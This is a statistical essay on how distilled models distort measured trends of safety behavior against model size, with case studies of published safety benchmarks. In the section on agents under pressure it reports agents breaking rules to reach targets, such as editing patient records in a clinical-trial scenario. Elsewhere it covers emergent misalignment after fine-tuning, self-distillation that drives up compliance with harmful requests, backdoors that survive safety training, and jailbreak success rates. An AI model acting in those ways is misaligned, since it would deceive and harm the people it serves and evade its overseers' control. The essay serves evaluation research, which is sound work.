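A researcher who doesn't record which models are distilled fits B against x alone. Least squares, the usual method, gives a slope of Cov(x, B)/Var(x), which is the covariance of size and behavior divided by the variance of size. Putting the equation for B into that fraction gives

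fitted slope = b + d·Cov(D, x)/Var(x)

The constant a drops out because it doesn't vary, and e drops out because it is unrelated to size. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician David Cox called this result Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper, and that economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula.

Call the fraction δ. If a share p of the models are distilled, its numerator is

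Cov(D, x) = p·(1 − p)·(average x of the distilled models − average x of the others)

δ is negative whenever the distilled models are the smaller ones, so the error d·δ has the opposite sign to d. If distilled models refuse more than other models of their size, the fitted slope is too low, and larger models appear to refuse less than they do. If distilled models refuse less, the slope is too high.

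This example uses four invented models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, and the two smaller ones are distilled. x is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, so its values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its covariance with distillation (1 if distilled, 0 if not) is −0.5 and its variance is 1.25, so δ is −0.4. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refuses.

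| True change per tenfold size (b) | Offset (d) | 1B, distilled | 10B, distilled | 100B | 1,000B | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +10 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 75 | +1 |
| +5 | −10 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 75 | +9 |
| −5 | +10 | 85 | 80 | 65 | 60 | −9 |
| −5 | −10 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 60 | −1 |
| +5 | +20 | 80 | 85 | 70 | 75 | −3 |
| −5 | −20 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 60 | +3 |

When the offset and the true trend have opposite signs, the fit exaggerates the trend. When they have the same sign, the fit shrinks it, and an offset larger than 5/0.4, or 12.5 points, reverses it. In the fifth row, refusals rise by 5 points from 1B to 10B and again from 100B to 1,000B, yet the line through all four models falls by 3 points per tenfold increase in size. A reader of that plot would conclude that scaling reduces refusals. In the last row, scaling reduces refusals but the plot shows them increasing.

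How much a given offset distorts the slope depends on the sizes of the models plotted. Google used a teacher to pretrain only the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, so δ is about −0.96, and an offset of 10 points would change the slope by 9.6 points per tenfold increase in size. The effect is this large because the line is fitted to only three models, whose sizes span about a factor of ten.

### When the behavior follows capability

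Distillation can distort a trend even if it leaves a model's dispositions alone. Suppose that the behavior depends only on capability K, perhaps because a model has to understand a disguised request before it can refuse it, and that both size and distillation raise capability:

K = k₀ + k·x + g·D

B = a + c·K

Substituting the first equation into the second gives b = c·k and d = c·g, so

fitted slope = c·(k + g·δ)

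Both k and g are positive, so an offset that comes through capability has the same sign as the true trend. When the distilled models are at the small end, this offset flattens the trend whether the behavior rises or falls with capability, and a very large offset reverses it. A disposition offset can also steepen the trend.

For example, suppose the four invented models would have capability scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 without distillation, and distillation adds 25 points to the two smaller ones. The scores become 45, 65, 60 and 80. If the refusal rate in percent is 10 plus half the score, the models refuse 32.5%, 42.5%, 40% and 50% of requests. The fitted slope is 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, and without distillation it would have been 10. Distillation hasn't changed the effect of size on capability or of capability on refusals. If refusals are plotted against capability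 instead of size, all four models lie on one line.

The ratio g/k expresses the gain from distillation as an equivalent increase in model size, in factors of ten. In Google's small-scale tests, a distilled 400M model had the same perplexity as an undistilled 1B one, so distillation was equivalent to a 2.5-fold increase in size, or 0.4 factors of ten. If the released Gemma 2 models gained as much, and if some behavior followed that kind of capability, a line through the family would show only 1 − 0.96 × 0.4, or 62%, of the true trend. The gain can be larger for mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek's 7B student scored slightly higher on AIME than a 32B model that DeepSeek had trained without a teacher, a gain of about 0.66 factors of ten. With that gain and Gemma 2's sizes, the line would show 37% of the true trend.

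Distillation should therefore flatten the trend more for some behaviors than for others. It adds little to a model's recall of rare facts, so behaviors that depend on such recall should keep most of their trend with size, while those that depend on multi-step reasoning should lose more of it.

A regression on size cannot distinguish the two kinds of offset, because both appear in it as d·D. Canale recommends reporting each trend twice, once as measured and once after subtracting the part that a capability score predicts. In the example above, the subtraction would correctly leave nothing, since size had no effect beyond capability. The subtraction would not remove an offset in disposition.

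### Students of one teacher are not independent

The error bars on a fitted line usually rest on the assumption that every point adds separate information. Students of one teacher may not, because whatever the teacher passes on moves all of them together. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who share a clinic. As Littenberg and MacLean (2006) explain in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, ignoring it makes confidence intervals too narrow. They measure the similarity within groups by the intraclass correlation

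ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between groups and σ_w² the variance within them. If students of the same teacher resemble one another no more than any other models do, ρ is 0. If they are identical, ρ is 1. For n models in groups of m, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many students a trial needs when the trial assigns whole seminar groups to a treatment.

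DeepSeek's R1 students, the small Qwen3 models, the two small Gemma 2 models and the two small Llama 3.2 models are 16 distilled models in four groups, an average of four per group. With an illustrative within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 16 models carry as much information as 6.4 independent ones. Because the groups are uneven, a more cautious calculation uses the size of the largest group, six, which gives a design effect of 3.5 and an effective sample of 4.6. With a ρ of 1 and groups of four, the effective sample would be only four, one for each group.

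A ρ of 0.5 would be unusually high in medicine. Littenberg and MacLean calculated ρ for 112 measurements on diabetes patients from 73 practices, and the median was 0.0185. Language models from one family seem to be much more alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared generations of Llama and Qwen models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, and found that behavior varied less within a family than between the two. It reported F = 5.73 (p = 0.07) for refusing harmless prompts and F = 3.42 (p = 0.14) for complying with harmful ones. These p-values fit a test on six models. If there were three from each family (m = 3), Littenberg and MacLean's formula, ρ = (F − 1)/(F − 1 + m), gives 0.61 and 0.45. Neither test reached significance, and the groups were families of models, not students of one teacher, so these values only make 0.5 a reasonable guess.

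The formula for n_eff applies to averages and to anything that is constant within a group. It doesn't apply to a size trend, because size varies within a group. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation of 40 groups of 10 observations with a ρ of 0.771. For a variable that was constant within each group, the variance of the estimated slope was 7.94 times the usual figure, which matches 1 + 9 × 0.771. For a variable that varied only within groups, it was 0.23 times the usual figure, so the usual error bars were too wide.

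DeepSeek's students range from 1.5B to 70B. If R1 pushed them all equally toward some behavior, their line would move up or down but keep the same slope, so sharing a teacher does little harm to an estimate of how they change with size. It does much more harm to an estimate of d, the difference between distilled and undistilled models, because all six offsets could come from one teacher. The harm is intermediate when a plot has one teacher's students at the small end and other models at the large end, because models in the same group are then closer in size. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) attributes the inflation to similarity within groups in both the explanatory variable and the unexplained part of the outcome.

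### China Unicom's six pairs

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom tested DeepSeek's six distilled models, each alongside a chat model of the same size, on Chinese multiple-choice questions about risky content. The table gives slopes from separate least-squares fits of accuracy against the logarithm of size for the distilled and chat models, in percentage points per tenfold increase in size. Five of the fits also include one of DeepSeek's 671B models, whose accuracy comes from an earlier paper by the same team.

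| Models in the fit | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chat models | 23.6 | 6.2 | 6 to 41 |
| Six students | 17.7 | 4.3 | 6 to 30 |
| Chat models without the 1.5B one | 18.2 | 10.2 | −14 to 51 |
| Students without the 1.5B one | 12.0 | 6.3 | −8 to 32 |
| Six students and R1 at 671B | 5.9 | 4.8 | −6 to 18 |
| The same without the 1.5B student | 0.0 | 4.5 | −12 to 12 |
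| Six students and R1 at 37B (active parameters) | 15.1 | 4.9 | 3 to 28 |
| Six students and V3 at 671B | 10.4 | 3.5 | 1 to 19 |
| Six chat models and V3 at 671B | 11.9 | 5.4 | −2 to 26 |

Accuracy rises with size in both groups of six, and it rises about 6 points more slowly among the students. The capability route predicts this flattening, but six pairs are too few to establish it. The slope of the difference between student and chat model is −6.0 with a standard error of 4.5, so the 95% interval runs from −18 to 6. With the same estimate, scatter and spread of sizes, about 16 pairs would be needed for the interval to just exclude zero, but DeepSeek released only six students.

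The 1.5B pair affects the trend more than any other pair. It accounts for 48% of the total squared spread in log size, and both of its models descend from a mathematics model. Without it, both slopes fall by more than 5 points and both intervals include zero.

The chat models also differ in more than size, because they mix Qwen's mathematics models, its general models and Llama. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the same test for five chat models from one generation, Qwen1.5, between 7B and 110B. Their accuracy rises by 8.2 points per tenfold increase in size, less than half the 18.2 points for the mixed chat models from 7B to 70B, though the interval around 8.2 is wide (−1 to 17). Among four chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters in the same paper, ChatGLM3-6B scored 41.16%, Baichuan2-7B 50.03%, Qwen1.5-7B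 79.39% and Yi-6B 86.01%. That 45-point range at nearly one size is far larger than the average gap between a DeepSeek student and its chat sibling, which is 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.5.

### Adding the teacher

Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper gives R1's accuracy as 71.41% in its table and 71.14% in its text. The table is correct, because the later paper's average of 73.63% for R1 and its six students is possible only if R1 scored about 71.4%. Four of the six students scored higher on this test than the finished version of R1.

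Accuracy rises steeply with size among the six students, but there is no clear trend once R1 is included. Adding R1 cuts the slope from 17.7 to 5.9, and to zero if the 1.5B student is left out. R1 is nearly ten times the size of the largest student and accounts for 52% of the variance in log size among the seven models, so the fitted line has to pass near it.

R1's own training explains only part of this fall. The line through the six students predicts an accuracy of 105% at 671B, which is impossible, so the trend has to level off before that size. The chat models level off too, with those at 14B, 32B and 70B all scoring between 87% and 92%. Adding V3, an ordinary chat model that scored 84.17%, also halves the chat models' slope, from 23.6 to 11.9.

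The rest of the fall does depend on how DeepSeek trained R1. R1 and V3 are the same size and were built from the same pretrained model, but their accuracies differ by 12.8 points. The students' slope is 10.4 with V3 as the seventh point and 5.9 with R1, and parameter count gives no reason to choose one over the other.

R1's position on the horizontal axis is also in doubt, because a researcher could plot either its total or its active parameters. If R1 is plotted at its active count of 37B, it falls among its students and the slope is 15.1. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that a sparse Qwen model with 3.5 billion active parameters scored about 12 points lower on safety than a dense 27B one, and suggests that active parameters matter more for safety. That comparison involves only one pair of models, and Li found that total parameters predict factual recall better. Nakao and Takemoto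 (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, classify DeepSeek V3.2 by its total count, 685B, which makes it the largest model in their study. Answering questions about risky content takes both knowledge and judgment, so either count is defensible, but the two give slopes that differ by a factor of two and a half.

### Mixing students and chat models in one plot

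China Unicom's twelve models include one student and one chat model at every size, so Cov(D, x) is zero. A line through all twelve has a slope of 20.6, halfway between the slope for the students and the slope for the chat models. Few collections of models are so balanced. A researcher might well combine DeepSeek's three smallest students, which are popular because they run on modest hardware, with Alibaba's and Meta's chat models at 14B, 32B and 70B.

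This mixture changes the slope for accuracy only slightly, to 21.8 from 23.6 for the chat models alone, but it greatly flattens the trend in harmful answers. Among the six chat models, the share of harmful answers falls by 6.5 points per tenfold increase in size. With students in the three smallest places, it falls by only 1.3. The three small students gave fewer harmful answers than their chat counterparts, so the offset and the trend are both negative and the formula predicts flattening. The flattening is stronger than a constant offset would produce because the largest offset (8.6 points) belongs to the 1.5B model, which is furthest from the average size.

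The same arithmetic applies to any unrecorded difference between the small and large models in a plot. DeepSeek's students refused between 55% and 63% of the risky requests, with a slope of −1.0 points per tenfold increase in size. The five Qwen1.5 chat models refused between 73% and 78%, with a slope of +0.8. Neither group's refusal rate changes much with size. But a line through the students at 1.5B, 7B and 14B and the Qwen1.5 models at 32B, 72B and 110B rises by 10.4 points per tenfold increase, with a p-value of 0.04 in an ordinary significance test.

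Distillation probably did not cause that false trend. The newer chat models that Zhang and colleagues paired with the students refused 60.65% of the requests on average, about as often as the students did. The 16-point gap is between Qwen1.5 and these later models, distilled or not. Adding a column for distillation to the data would remove the false trend here, but the researcher would wrongly attribute the gap to distillation.

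### A break in the series or only noise

How far a single distilled model tilts a line depends on its offset and its position. If distillation moves the model at size xᵢ by d, the fitted slope changes by

d·(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x over all the models. With China Unicom's six sizes, an offset of +10 points changes the slope by −5.3 if it belongs to the 1.5B model, by +0.5 at 14B and by +4.6 at 70B. A distilled model near the middle of the range adds scatter and raises or lowers the line slightly, but hardly tilts it.

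Distilled models also add only noise, whatever their sizes, if their offsets average out to zero at each size. This could happen in a large collection where many developers distilled models of all sizes from many teachers, some more cautious than others. The estimated slope would then be right on average, but with a wider confidence interval. With few teachers, the offsets may not average out, because several students can share one offset.

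A break in the trend occurs when developers distill only the models below a certain size, which shifts the results of those models but not the larger ones. Google changes its recipe between 9B and 27B in Gemma 2, and Alibaba does so at about 30B in Qwen3. More test questions or repeated runs will not correct the slope in families like these, because they make the measurements more precise without changing which models were distilled.

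The usual remedy is to put D into the regression, which fits two parallel lines, one for distilled models and one for the others. The slope then comes only from comparisons within each group, which reduces precision. In the example with four invented models, the squared spread in x falls from 5 to 1, so with the same scatter the standard error grows by a factor of √5, about 2.2. The remedy fails for Gemma 2 because the 27B model is the only undistilled one. Its line can pass exactly through it, so the slope comes from the 2B and 9B models alone, with no data left to estimate the error. A researcher could still use the formula for δ to calculate how large an offset would have to be to produce the observed trend, which is a useful check when the offset can't be measured.

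Fitting parallel lines also assumes that size has the same effect in both groups, which is often false for whole families. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, in five model families. Every family followed a straight line on logarithmic axes but had its own slope. Doubling a model's size multiplied the probe's error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3, so a tenfold increase would cut the error by about 60% for Qwen3.5 and 21% for Ministral-3. The effect of size on capability also varies between families. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) report in *INCLUDE-2.0* that between 8B and 70B, Llama 3.1 gains 19.8 points on multilingual exam questions and the Swiss model Apertus gains 0.5. If families have different slopes, a line through small models from one family and large models from another doesn't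 measure the slope of either.

Fitting a separate level and slope for each family requires at least two model sizes per family, and at least three to judge how much models scatter around the line. Nakao and Takemoto use a mixed-effects regression, a common compromise that treats family differences as draws from a shared distribution and so needs fewer models per family. They also separate the effect of release date, which matters because newer small models are more capable than older ones of the same size.

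These methods depend on grouping the models correctly. A researcher could group DeepSeek's 8B student with Llama, because of its starting weights, or with DeepSeek, because of its teacher. Either choice gives it the same family level as models whose safety training it never had.

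## Do published size trends hold up once distilled models are identified, and what could replace parameter count?

Grouping models correctly requires knowing how each one was made, and few studies that relate safety to size include this information. Developers' own reports fill some of the gaps. Based on those reports, only one of the size trends in five recent studies is clearly independent of distillation, and that trend depends on a handful of very large models.

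### Huawei's 32 open models

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They sent each model harmful requests from five benchmarks under several test conditions, took its highest attack success rate on each benchmark, and averaged those rates. They found no general relation between this average and size. Larger models were safer in the Gemma 3 family but less safe in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families. The study included only two sizes each of Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Llama, so the trends in those families are single comparisons.

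At least 12 of the 32 models were trained with a teacher model. The Huawei team labels five as distilled: the 7B, 14B, 32B and 70B R1 students, and the later 8B student that DeepSeek built on Qwen3. The Qwen3 report documents teachers for three more (8B, 14B and 30B-A3B). Google's Gemma 3 report describes using distillation to train that family, which adds the 12B and 27B models. Mistral reports that it made its Ministral 3 models by pruning and distilling a larger one, which adds two 14B models.

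These 12 models include both the R1-distilled family, which is among the three least safe families in the study, and Gemma 3, which is among the three safest. Differences like these can cancel out in a plot of all 32 models, so the lack of a general trend is only weak evidence that size has no effect.

The Qwen3 family shows how much the size trend depends on the training recipe and scoring. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to SORRY-Bench prompts with no added attack. The version used here has 9,236 harmful prompts.

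| Model | Documented teacher in post-training | Reasoning or answer unsafe | Final answer unsafe | Unsafe when answering without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | 15.6 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | 15.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B, for the first stage only | 21.9 | 13.3 | 7.0 |

The 32B model looks clearly less safe than the 8B model in reasoning mode, but slightly safer without reasoning. Most of the gap in reasoning mode comes from the reasoning text, since the final answers differ by less than two points. The Huawei team counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe, and acknowledges that its automated judge sometimes flags reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

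Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B have nearly the same total size, yet they are 6.5 points apart in reasoning mode. Only the 30B model went through Alibaba's on-policy distillation, but it is also a mixture of experts, so distillation may not be the cause. A later update to the 30B model changed the results far more than size did. In a harder test condition, the new reasoning version that Alibaba released in July 2025 gave unsafe responses 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the original.

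The Huawei team concludes that distilling reasoning into a model systematically weakens its safety. The team's strongest example is DeepSeek's 70B student, whose attack success rate on the AdvBench benchmark was 58.6% in one condition, against 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But DeepSeek built its student from Llama 3.3, so the gap also includes the effect of whatever Meta changed between the two releases.

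The team compared the 14B and 32B students with their base checkpoints, which Zhou, Zhang, Kini and their colleagues did not do in their studies of DeepSeek's students. In the same condition, the 32B student was safer than its base checkpoint and the 14B student was about as safe as its own. Distillation was associated with higher attack success in the hardest condition, so the effect is too uneven to call systematic.

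The 8B student built on Qwen3 is another exception. On SORRY-Bench, it gave unsafe responses 9.0% of the time in one condition, against 16.1% for Qwen3-8B. In a harder condition, the rates were nearly equal (37.3% and 36.5%). The Huawei team treats Qwen3-8B as the student's source, but DeepSeek started from the base checkpoint. Alibaba also distilled Qwen3-8B, so the comparison is between students of two different teachers.

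### The levelling-off near 4B parameters

In *aiXamine* (2026), Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute scored more than 120 models in nine areas, including hallucination, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks. They report that the average score across the nine areas rises with model size up to about 4B parameters and then levels off, and infer that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviors.

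One of the nine areas, called Safety Alignment, measures how well a model handles harmful or unethical prompts. The table shows it beside the overall score and the score for avoiding hallucination. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Overall | Safety Alignment | Avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 59.0 | 94.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.5 | 96.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.4 | 85.2 | 68.8 |
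| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.9 | 86.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 61.1 | 93.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 | 93.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 92.8 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.5 | 92.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.9 | 97.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 94.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 96.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0 | 94.1 | 72.1 |

Safety Alignment does not rise with size in any of the three families. Much of the rise in the overall score comes from areas such as hallucination, which depend heavily on what a model knows and can do. The results therefore don't support a minimum size for handling harmful requests safely.

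In Qwen3.5, Safety Alignment falls by 11 points between 2B and 4B, while resistance to jailbreaks rises from 62.8 to 98.6. Both scores then stay within about 1.5 points up to 27B. Opposite shifts at one size, followed by little change, are more likely to come from a change in training or default settings than from parameter count.

Deniz and colleagues treat the models in each family as sharing an architecture and post-training and differing only in size, but the Llama models differ in other ways. Meta pruned and distilled the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1, and the 8B and 70B models come from two other releases. The overall score rises by 7.9 points from 1B to 3B and by only 1.0 from 3B to 8B, so the curve levels off where the training recipe changes. If distillation raised the 3B model's score, an undistilled series would level off at a larger size. Google describes one distillation recipe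 for the whole Gemma 3 family, and that family's overall score rises about as fast from 4B to 12B as from 1B to 4B.

The study labels seven models as distilled, all made by DeepSeek or the company Deep Cogito from other developers' models. DeepSeek's 8B Llama student scored 73.4 on Safety Alignment, 23 points below Llama 3.1 8B. The four Llama models from 1B to 70B scored within three points of one another, so lineage made a far larger difference than size.

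The same student scored 2.6 on resistance to misleading wording, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9. Deniz and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of an on-policy stage in DeepSeek's distillation, which they argue makes a student overfit the teacher's exact text. But DeepSeek's 8B Qwen3 student, which they place in the same group, scored 65.6. Guessing would also score far above 2.6, since these tests have only two or three possible answers. The student's answers were probably missing or malformed, perhaps because its long reasoning exceeded the study's limit of 2,048 tokens.

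### Emergent misalignment above 200B

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4B to 671B parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They then had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as power and deception, and scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured the effect as the secure copy's score minus the insecure copy's.

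The effect grew with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. GPT-4o did too, but OpenAI has not published its size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200B.

Distilled models do not explain this trend. Of the nine models below 200B, only the chat-tuned Qwen3 models at 4B and 30B could have a documented teacher. Even that is uncertain, because "Instruct" in their names suggests later updates that the Qwen3 report doesn't cover. Their average effects were 0.00 and 0.27. The published effects, averaged over runs, give a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of size for all 13 models, and 0.76 without those two. (The published 0.67 must rest on slightly different inputs.)

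The trend depends instead on the four models at 200B or above. Among the nine smaller models the correlation is 0.34, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a sample. Two of the four large models are the base and chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, so they are not independent. The choice of size measure also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein plot total parameters, but by active parameters DeepSeek-V3.1 would be at 37B and Qwen3-235B at 22B, both smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, which showed a significant effect in only one run. They warn that the largest models or differences between families could explain the correlation, although it was stronger (r = 0.90) when they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice.

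Distillation could matter more to the evidence they cite from smaller models. Chua and colleagues found that about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned after medical fine-tuning, compared with 0% to 9% for Qwen3-8B. This gap may reflect distillation as well as size, because the 8B model was distilled from a larger Qwen3 model and the 32B model was not. Dickson and colleagues tested models from 1B to 32B and found a weak tendency for larger models to be less misaligned (p = 0.07).

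### Agents under pressure and models that teach themselves

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target. In one scenario, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file are eligible, and the agent can edit their records. The benchmark has 40 scenarios, each in two versions, so most models had 80 runs.

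Comparisons within two model families gave opposite results. The smaller gpt-oss model broke the rules in 23 runs and the larger one in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.6-27B broke them in 35 runs and the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview in 23. That difference is on the edge of statistical significance, but the Max model's size is unpublished, so the pair can't be used to estimate how much rule-breaking changes with size.

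There is also no public record of whether either smaller model was trained using the larger one. Miles Li and colleagues say their benchmark supports comparisons between particular releases, but not causal claims about training.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied models that act as their own teachers. The teacher sees an extra cue in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the cue. The updated student then teaches the next round. They trained on 20 harmful prompts that the models initially handled safely, with harmless cues such as the word "Excellent". On SORRY-Bench, Qwen3-14B went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to complying with 97%.

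They also ran the experiment on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and report that misalignment became more severe with size. Alibaba had distilled the five smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B, and the 32B model may have been their teacher, so any difference between 14B and 32B could come from how the models were trained. A steady rise across the five smaller models would be better evidence about size, because they went through the same stages of post-training.

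### A fixed recipe from 0.5B to 72B

A researcher can avoid much of this confounding by applying one training recipe at every size. Canale did this in a preregistered pilot, in which he fixed the analysis before seeing the results. The pilot covers five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. It measures the effort needed to correct a behavior, which he calls the alignment burden, and models it as a power of size:

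B(N) = a · N^α

In the pilot, B is the compute that safety fine-tuning needs to bring a model's rate of bad answers below a fixed target. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, it is 144 times larger for a 72B model than for a 0.5B model. Correcting the behavior then takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow if the exponent α is below 1, and a growing share if α is above 1. The third column below is calculated from the exponents.

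| Behavior | Exponent | Effort at 72B relative to 0.5B | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 11 times | Scaling helps |
| Flattering the user | 0.89 | 83 times | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | No single figure | – | Undetermined |

The exponent for flattery fell to 0.83 when Canale added two training runs at 72B. He could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples if he knew its trigger, but ordinary safety training did not remove it at four of the five model sizes.

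These exponents don't measure whether larger models behave better before correction, so they neither confirm nor refute the trends in the other studies. They also depend on the choice of target. The result for false answers became much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error, probably because larger models start with fewer false answers to correct.

The pilot is also limited because it used one fine-tuning method for each behavior and tested the models with two-choice questions. Canale held only the safety training constant, so the five models still differ in how Alibaba built them. The results for false answers and dispositions held up on Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, which Alibaba pretrained in the same stages and had not yet distilled in post-training. But the result for dispositions depended on the smallest of those models.

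Extrapolating beyond 72B is risky because the local exponents rise toward 1 at the larger sizes. Canale proves that the local exponent must rise with size when a burden is the sum of power laws with different exponents. For an invented example, suppose one part of the burden is 9·N^0.4 and another is N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters. At 1B the first part dominates and the combined exponent is 0.48. At 1,000B the second dominates and the exponent is about 1.17. Someone who measured only small models would conclude that correction takes a shrinking share of the budget, but its share grows at large sizes.

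### Marking, dropping or pairing distilled models

Researchers who rely on released models need another way to handle distillation, such as including it as a variable in the regression. But a single yes-or-no variable treats all distillation alike. In the Huawei data, it would give the same offset to the R1 students and Gemma 3, which are at opposite ends of the safety ranking. Separate variables for the R1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models would each be based on only two to five models.

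Undisclosed teachers cause a problem that more columns can't solve. Suppose that distillation shifts a behavior by d at any given size, and that a share q of the models marked as undistilled did have a teacher. The measured difference between the two groups is then

d − q·d = (1 − q)·d

If the true shift is −20 points and a quarter of the supposedly undistilled models are mislabeled, the researcher measures −15 points. If the mislabeled models are mostly small, the slope also stays partly biased. The researcher cannot determine the mislabeled fraction, q, from the data.

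Dropping the distilled models is simpler, but it can replace one confounder with another. Without its 12 documented students, the Huawei study would have seven models below 10B, six of them from 2024 or earlier, and nine above 30B, seven of them from 2025. The Huawei team found that newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral releases were safer than older ones, so the remaining plot would mix the effects of size and age. A single family may have only one or two models left. Qwen3 would keep only its 32B and 235B chat models, and Gemma 2 only its 27B model.

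Matched pairs compare a distilled model with an undistilled one of the same size and starting checkpoint. Choosing the wrong counterpart is easy, as the Huawei team did when it matched the 70B student with Llama 3.1. The small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models have no public undistilled counterpart. Even perfect pairs measure only the effect of distillation, so measuring the effect of size would require pairs at several sizes.

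### Other horizontal axes

Plotting behavior against a capability score makes sense when the behavior depends on capability, but distillation changes some capabilities more than others. DeepSeek's 7B student would rank higher on AIME scores than the 32B model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher, but it should stay near other 7B models on the factual-knowledge probes. A researcher has to decide which capability matters for the behavior, and nobody has established that for refusals.

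Plotting behavior against capability can also make it look as if greater capability removed a disposition that the model was never trained to have. For example, a plot of safety against reasoning for DeepSeek's 8B Llama student and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would suggest that better reasoning makes models less safe, when the student simply never had Meta's chat tuning. Canale cites evidence that many safety benchmarks themselves correlate highly with capability, so plotting one against capability partly compares capability with itself.

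Another option is to count the teacher's compute as part of the student's, but this can give absurd results. Training Gemma 2 took an estimated 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the 9B model and 2.1 × 10²⁴ for the 27B model. If the 27B model was the teacher, adding the operations used to train it and to score the student's training text brings the 9B model's total to about 3 × 10²⁴, which is more than its teacher's.

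Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students would avoid that, but the shares would be arbitrary because developers also train teachers to use or sell. DeepSeek's six students would each have the same large amount added, which would place them close together on a logarithmic axis and hide most of the difference in their sizes. Compute also doesn't account for dispositions, since a cautious teacher and a reckless one can take the same amount to train.

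One advantage of parameter count over these alternatives is that it measures a property of the model itself. It remains a sensible axis for comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and for studying behaviors that depend on stored facts. For released models of mixed origin, no single axis can remove the effect of lineage.

All of these remedies need information that developers often withhold. OpenAI has not published a full lineage for gpt-oss, and the Qwen3 report doesn't cover Alibaba's later updates. The two gpt-oss sizes differ by 7.5 points on the constraint-violation benchmark, so an undisclosed teacher that shifted the smaller model's score by that much would account for the whole gap.

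### What a student's record shows about a larger model

A student can provide evidence about its teacher if the experiment includes a control. If a student trained on harmless text develops a disposition that an otherwise identical student of another teacher lacks, the first teacher probably has that disposition. A safe student is only weak evidence of a safe teacher, because weakened refusals and backdoors don't always pass from teacher to student.

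Released students seldom have such a control, and their test results can make a larger model look safer or less safe than it is. Qwen3-8B gave fewer unsafe responses than Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode and slightly more without reasoning, so a developer who had tested only the 8B model in one mode could have been wrong about the larger one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the chat-tuned Qwen3 models at 4B and 30B showed no emergent misalignment, but Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs. If those small models did learn from the 235B model, testing them alone would not have revealed its emergent misalignment.

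Results from dangerous-capability tests carry over more easily from large models to small ones than from small to large. Meta, for example, relied on weapons tests of its larger Llama models when assessing smaller ones. If a student model fails such a test, its teacher may still pass, because the teacher can store more of the rare facts that the task may require.

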